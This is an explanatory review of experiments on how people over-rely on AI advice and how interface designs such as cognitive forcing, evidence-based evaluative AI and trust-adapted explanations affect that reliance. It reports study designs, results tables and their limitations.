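Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a required pause to interrupt a snap diagnosis. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with an AI that gave advice about food.

The 199 crowd workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a substitute with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save. For a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Users could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

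Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people choose an answer themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

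The explanation was the same in both AI columns, so over-reliance fell because of how and when people saw it. This supports the view that an immediate answer discourages people from thinking. Even so, people with the forcing designs did far worse on these meals than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Forcing did not raise overall accuracy, apparently because people also made less use of correct advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. With a more accurate AI, that loss could have outweighed the gain.

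People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more difficult to work with. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. The paper's conclusion that people dislike the designs that help them most therefore depends largely on correlations. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Similarly, the most popular layout for reasoning traces was not the best for locating errors. Some dislike would be unsurprising, since people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to an analysis of more than 100 studies described in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM).

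Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking (those with a high need for cognition), though this inequality is much clearer on the harder of two measures. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient to replace and a suitable substitute) from 2% to 11% in this group and only from 3% to 6% among the others. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

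### Leaving the last step to the user

People who decide first may catch more errors because they study the AI's explanation more closely, or just because they stick to their own answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured what people learned as a sign of closer study.

Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, was the basis of three questions. People answered one before getting any help, one with help and one afterwards. When their scores rose, the researchers calculated learning as

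learning = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who improved from 50% to 75% would score 0.5, because that is half of the possible improvement. The table compares each kind of help with a baseline in which people learned only whether their answer was right. Each row is a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people.

| Help from the AI | Learning with the AI | Learning in the baseline |
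|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. People who read only that avocados are high in fat, for example, had to think about the explanation to work out which meal it favoured. Those who decided first could compare the AI's answer with their own and ignore the explanation. The researchers suggest that deciding first may reduce over-reliance by making people reflect on what they already know.

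These experiments couldn't test whether hiding the recommendation helps people reject wrong advice, because the AI was always right. The layout may also have contributed to the results, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other designs. As with forcing, people with a high need for cognition benefited more, scoring 0.39 for learning compared with 0.26 for the others.

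Designers can also keep the recommendation and leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

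Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so on these tasks people shown partial explanations missed some errors that full ones would have helped them catch. If full explanations mainly encouraged people to stop thinking, partial ones should have done better. The result fits the cost-benefit model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since partial explanations leave users more to work out before they can check the answer. Leaving out details might work better on tasks where even a full explanation doesn't show whether the answer is right.

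### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change. He criticised the usual design, in which an AI gives an answer and then justifies it, as "recommend and defend". In his alternative, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each plausible option and leaves the choice to the user. A doctor who suspects influenza could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for pneumonia. The idea draws on research showing that people often narrow the options by intuition and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), the approach takes more effort, so it is meant for important decisions that allow time for exploration.

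Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of it with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from six features, such as age and location. Its weight was

weight = log [P(feature if the price is in this range) / P(feature if it is not)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the others. A fireplace is three times as common among high-priced houses, so it has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A feature with a negative weight counts against the price range.

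One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence about all three price ranges, but not the prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. For the last two groups, "over-reliance" means agreeing with a wrong prediction they had not seen.

| Average result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for hidden prediction | Evidence for all options |
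|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Total time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so it penalises confident mistakes most heavily. People who saw evidence for all the options had significantly better scores than both other groups and took no longer.

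They were also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with the AI 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction. However, their under-reliance was 6.6 points higher. If these rates held, the design would reduce the number of correct answers when the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if every avoided error became a correct answer.

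Hiding the prediction was not enough to produce this benefit. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction had trouble telling which price range the evidence supported, and often ignored it. Explanations without recommendations had worked in Gajos and Mamykina's study, where participants could easily see which meal "avocados are high in fat" supported.

The evidence could still mislead people. In a follow-up in which people explained their choices, everyone who saw evidence for all the options chose "medium" as the price of one house because the evidence supported that answer, but the correct answer was "high". Evaluative AI does not show the AI's prediction, but the evidence comes from the same model and can be wrong in the same way.

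### When people have to ask for the evidence

Le and colleagues showed the evidence on the screen from the start, but Miller also wanted users to choose which evidence to see and when. Kornowicz (2024) tested that part of the idea in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* by putting the evidence for and against behind two buttons.

The 375 participants each read 20 facts about four real people in Germany and estimated the chance that each person's income was above the median. They received a fixed £3 plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. The AI was a simple model that classified 15 of the 20 people in the experiment correctly.

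| What participants saw | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The group with buttons had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. However, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and the averages are imprecise because each person made only four estimates. People with the buttons took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people without AI, and this difference was statistically significant.

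Kornowicz concludes that people engaged only superficially with the evidence. The clicks alone do not establish this, because 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened both sides every time, whereas most people in the experiment with Theta never opened a source. People's later descriptions of their decisions support the conclusion better. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, such as education or age, compared with 1.6 for those with the buttons. Those with the buttons may have let the AI do some of the weighing for them, though they may also have used facts they didn't mention.

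The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that hiding the evidence caused the poorer result. They used different models and facts, and one had three possible answers while the other had two. The better comparison is between the two groups that saw the same evidence about incomes, one immediately and the other on request. The group with immediate access did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. The evidence could not establish the answer in either experiment, so people who studied it carefully could still be wrong.

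A newer experiment looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. An AI based on GPT-4 was right 70% of the time. The researchers separated people's ability to tell real themes from false ones (sensitivity) from their readiness to accept a theme (threshold):

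sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −[Z(H) + Z(F)] / 2

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a neutral threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 90% of real themes and 34% of false ones is equally good at telling them apart, but has a threshold of about −0.4, which means they need less evidence to accept a theme.

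Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. The threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, which was not a significant difference. This group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

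Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. It fits the argument that explanations make people easier to persuade, but it may not have been harmful here. The starting threshold in their statistical model was very cautious (1.16), so lowering it could have corrected an excessive reluctance to say yes. They compared each design with having no AI, but report no direct test of evidence alone against a recommendation. Evaluative AI is at an early stage, and Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, are still proposing how to build it.

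### Adapting the explanation to the user's trust

The same explanation might help a sceptical user consider good advice and make a trusting user less careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied the display according to the user's trust. Each lay person answered 30 science questions, and each doctor diagnosed 30 patients from written descriptions. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

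When trust was below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers analysed cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Compared with no added reasons, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31% and raised final accuracy by 10 to 19% when trust was low. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% and raised final accuracy by 8 to 20% when trust was high. Giving supporting explanations all the time was less effective and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

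These gains came from real people, but in most of the experiments the AI was simulated, and a random draw determined whether it was right. The researchers also ran one test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

| Moments of low or high trust | No added reasons | Reasons adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
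| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since they had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision when shown supporting explanations. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no extra information also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. The added reasons could also have changed people's later trust ratings, and therefore which cases counted as low or high trust, so these comparisons are less reliable than comparisons of whole groups.

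In practice, it is hard to know how much a user trusts the AI. Participants had to rate their trust after every problem, which would soon become tiresome in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar records, but the best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings. Participants also learned the correct answer after each problem, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn it or never find out.

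### Explaining only when the AI is confident

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high, which a system can measure without asking the user anything. To test how explanations affect beliefs about patients' illnesses, they had 257 Chinese medical students divide 100 percentage points among five diagnoses for each of 15 cases, see advice from GPT-4o, and divide the points again. The advice was right in about 73% of cases, and roughly half of the students also saw reasons for it.

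| Average probability given to the correct diagnosis | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI right, student initially wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI wrong, student initially right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations made students more likely to believe both right and wrong advice. The harm was greatest for students who had started with the correct diagnosis and then saw a persuasive argument for a wrong one. (The paper's abstract gives smaller average effects than this table, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.)

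Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining advice only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, or only to less skilled users, would be worth 25 to 40% more than always explaining. They calculated this gain, but nobody has measured it, because no group in the experiment saw explanations only for confident advice.

Judging by the averages in the table, the threshold should probably be fairly low. An explanation added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong, so it helped on average whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeded about 44%. A higher threshold would withhold useful explanations unless wrong diagnoses did much more harm than right ones did good. The rule would still show full explanations for the AI's confident errors. And once users noticed that explanations came only with confident advice, they might stop checking whenever they saw one.
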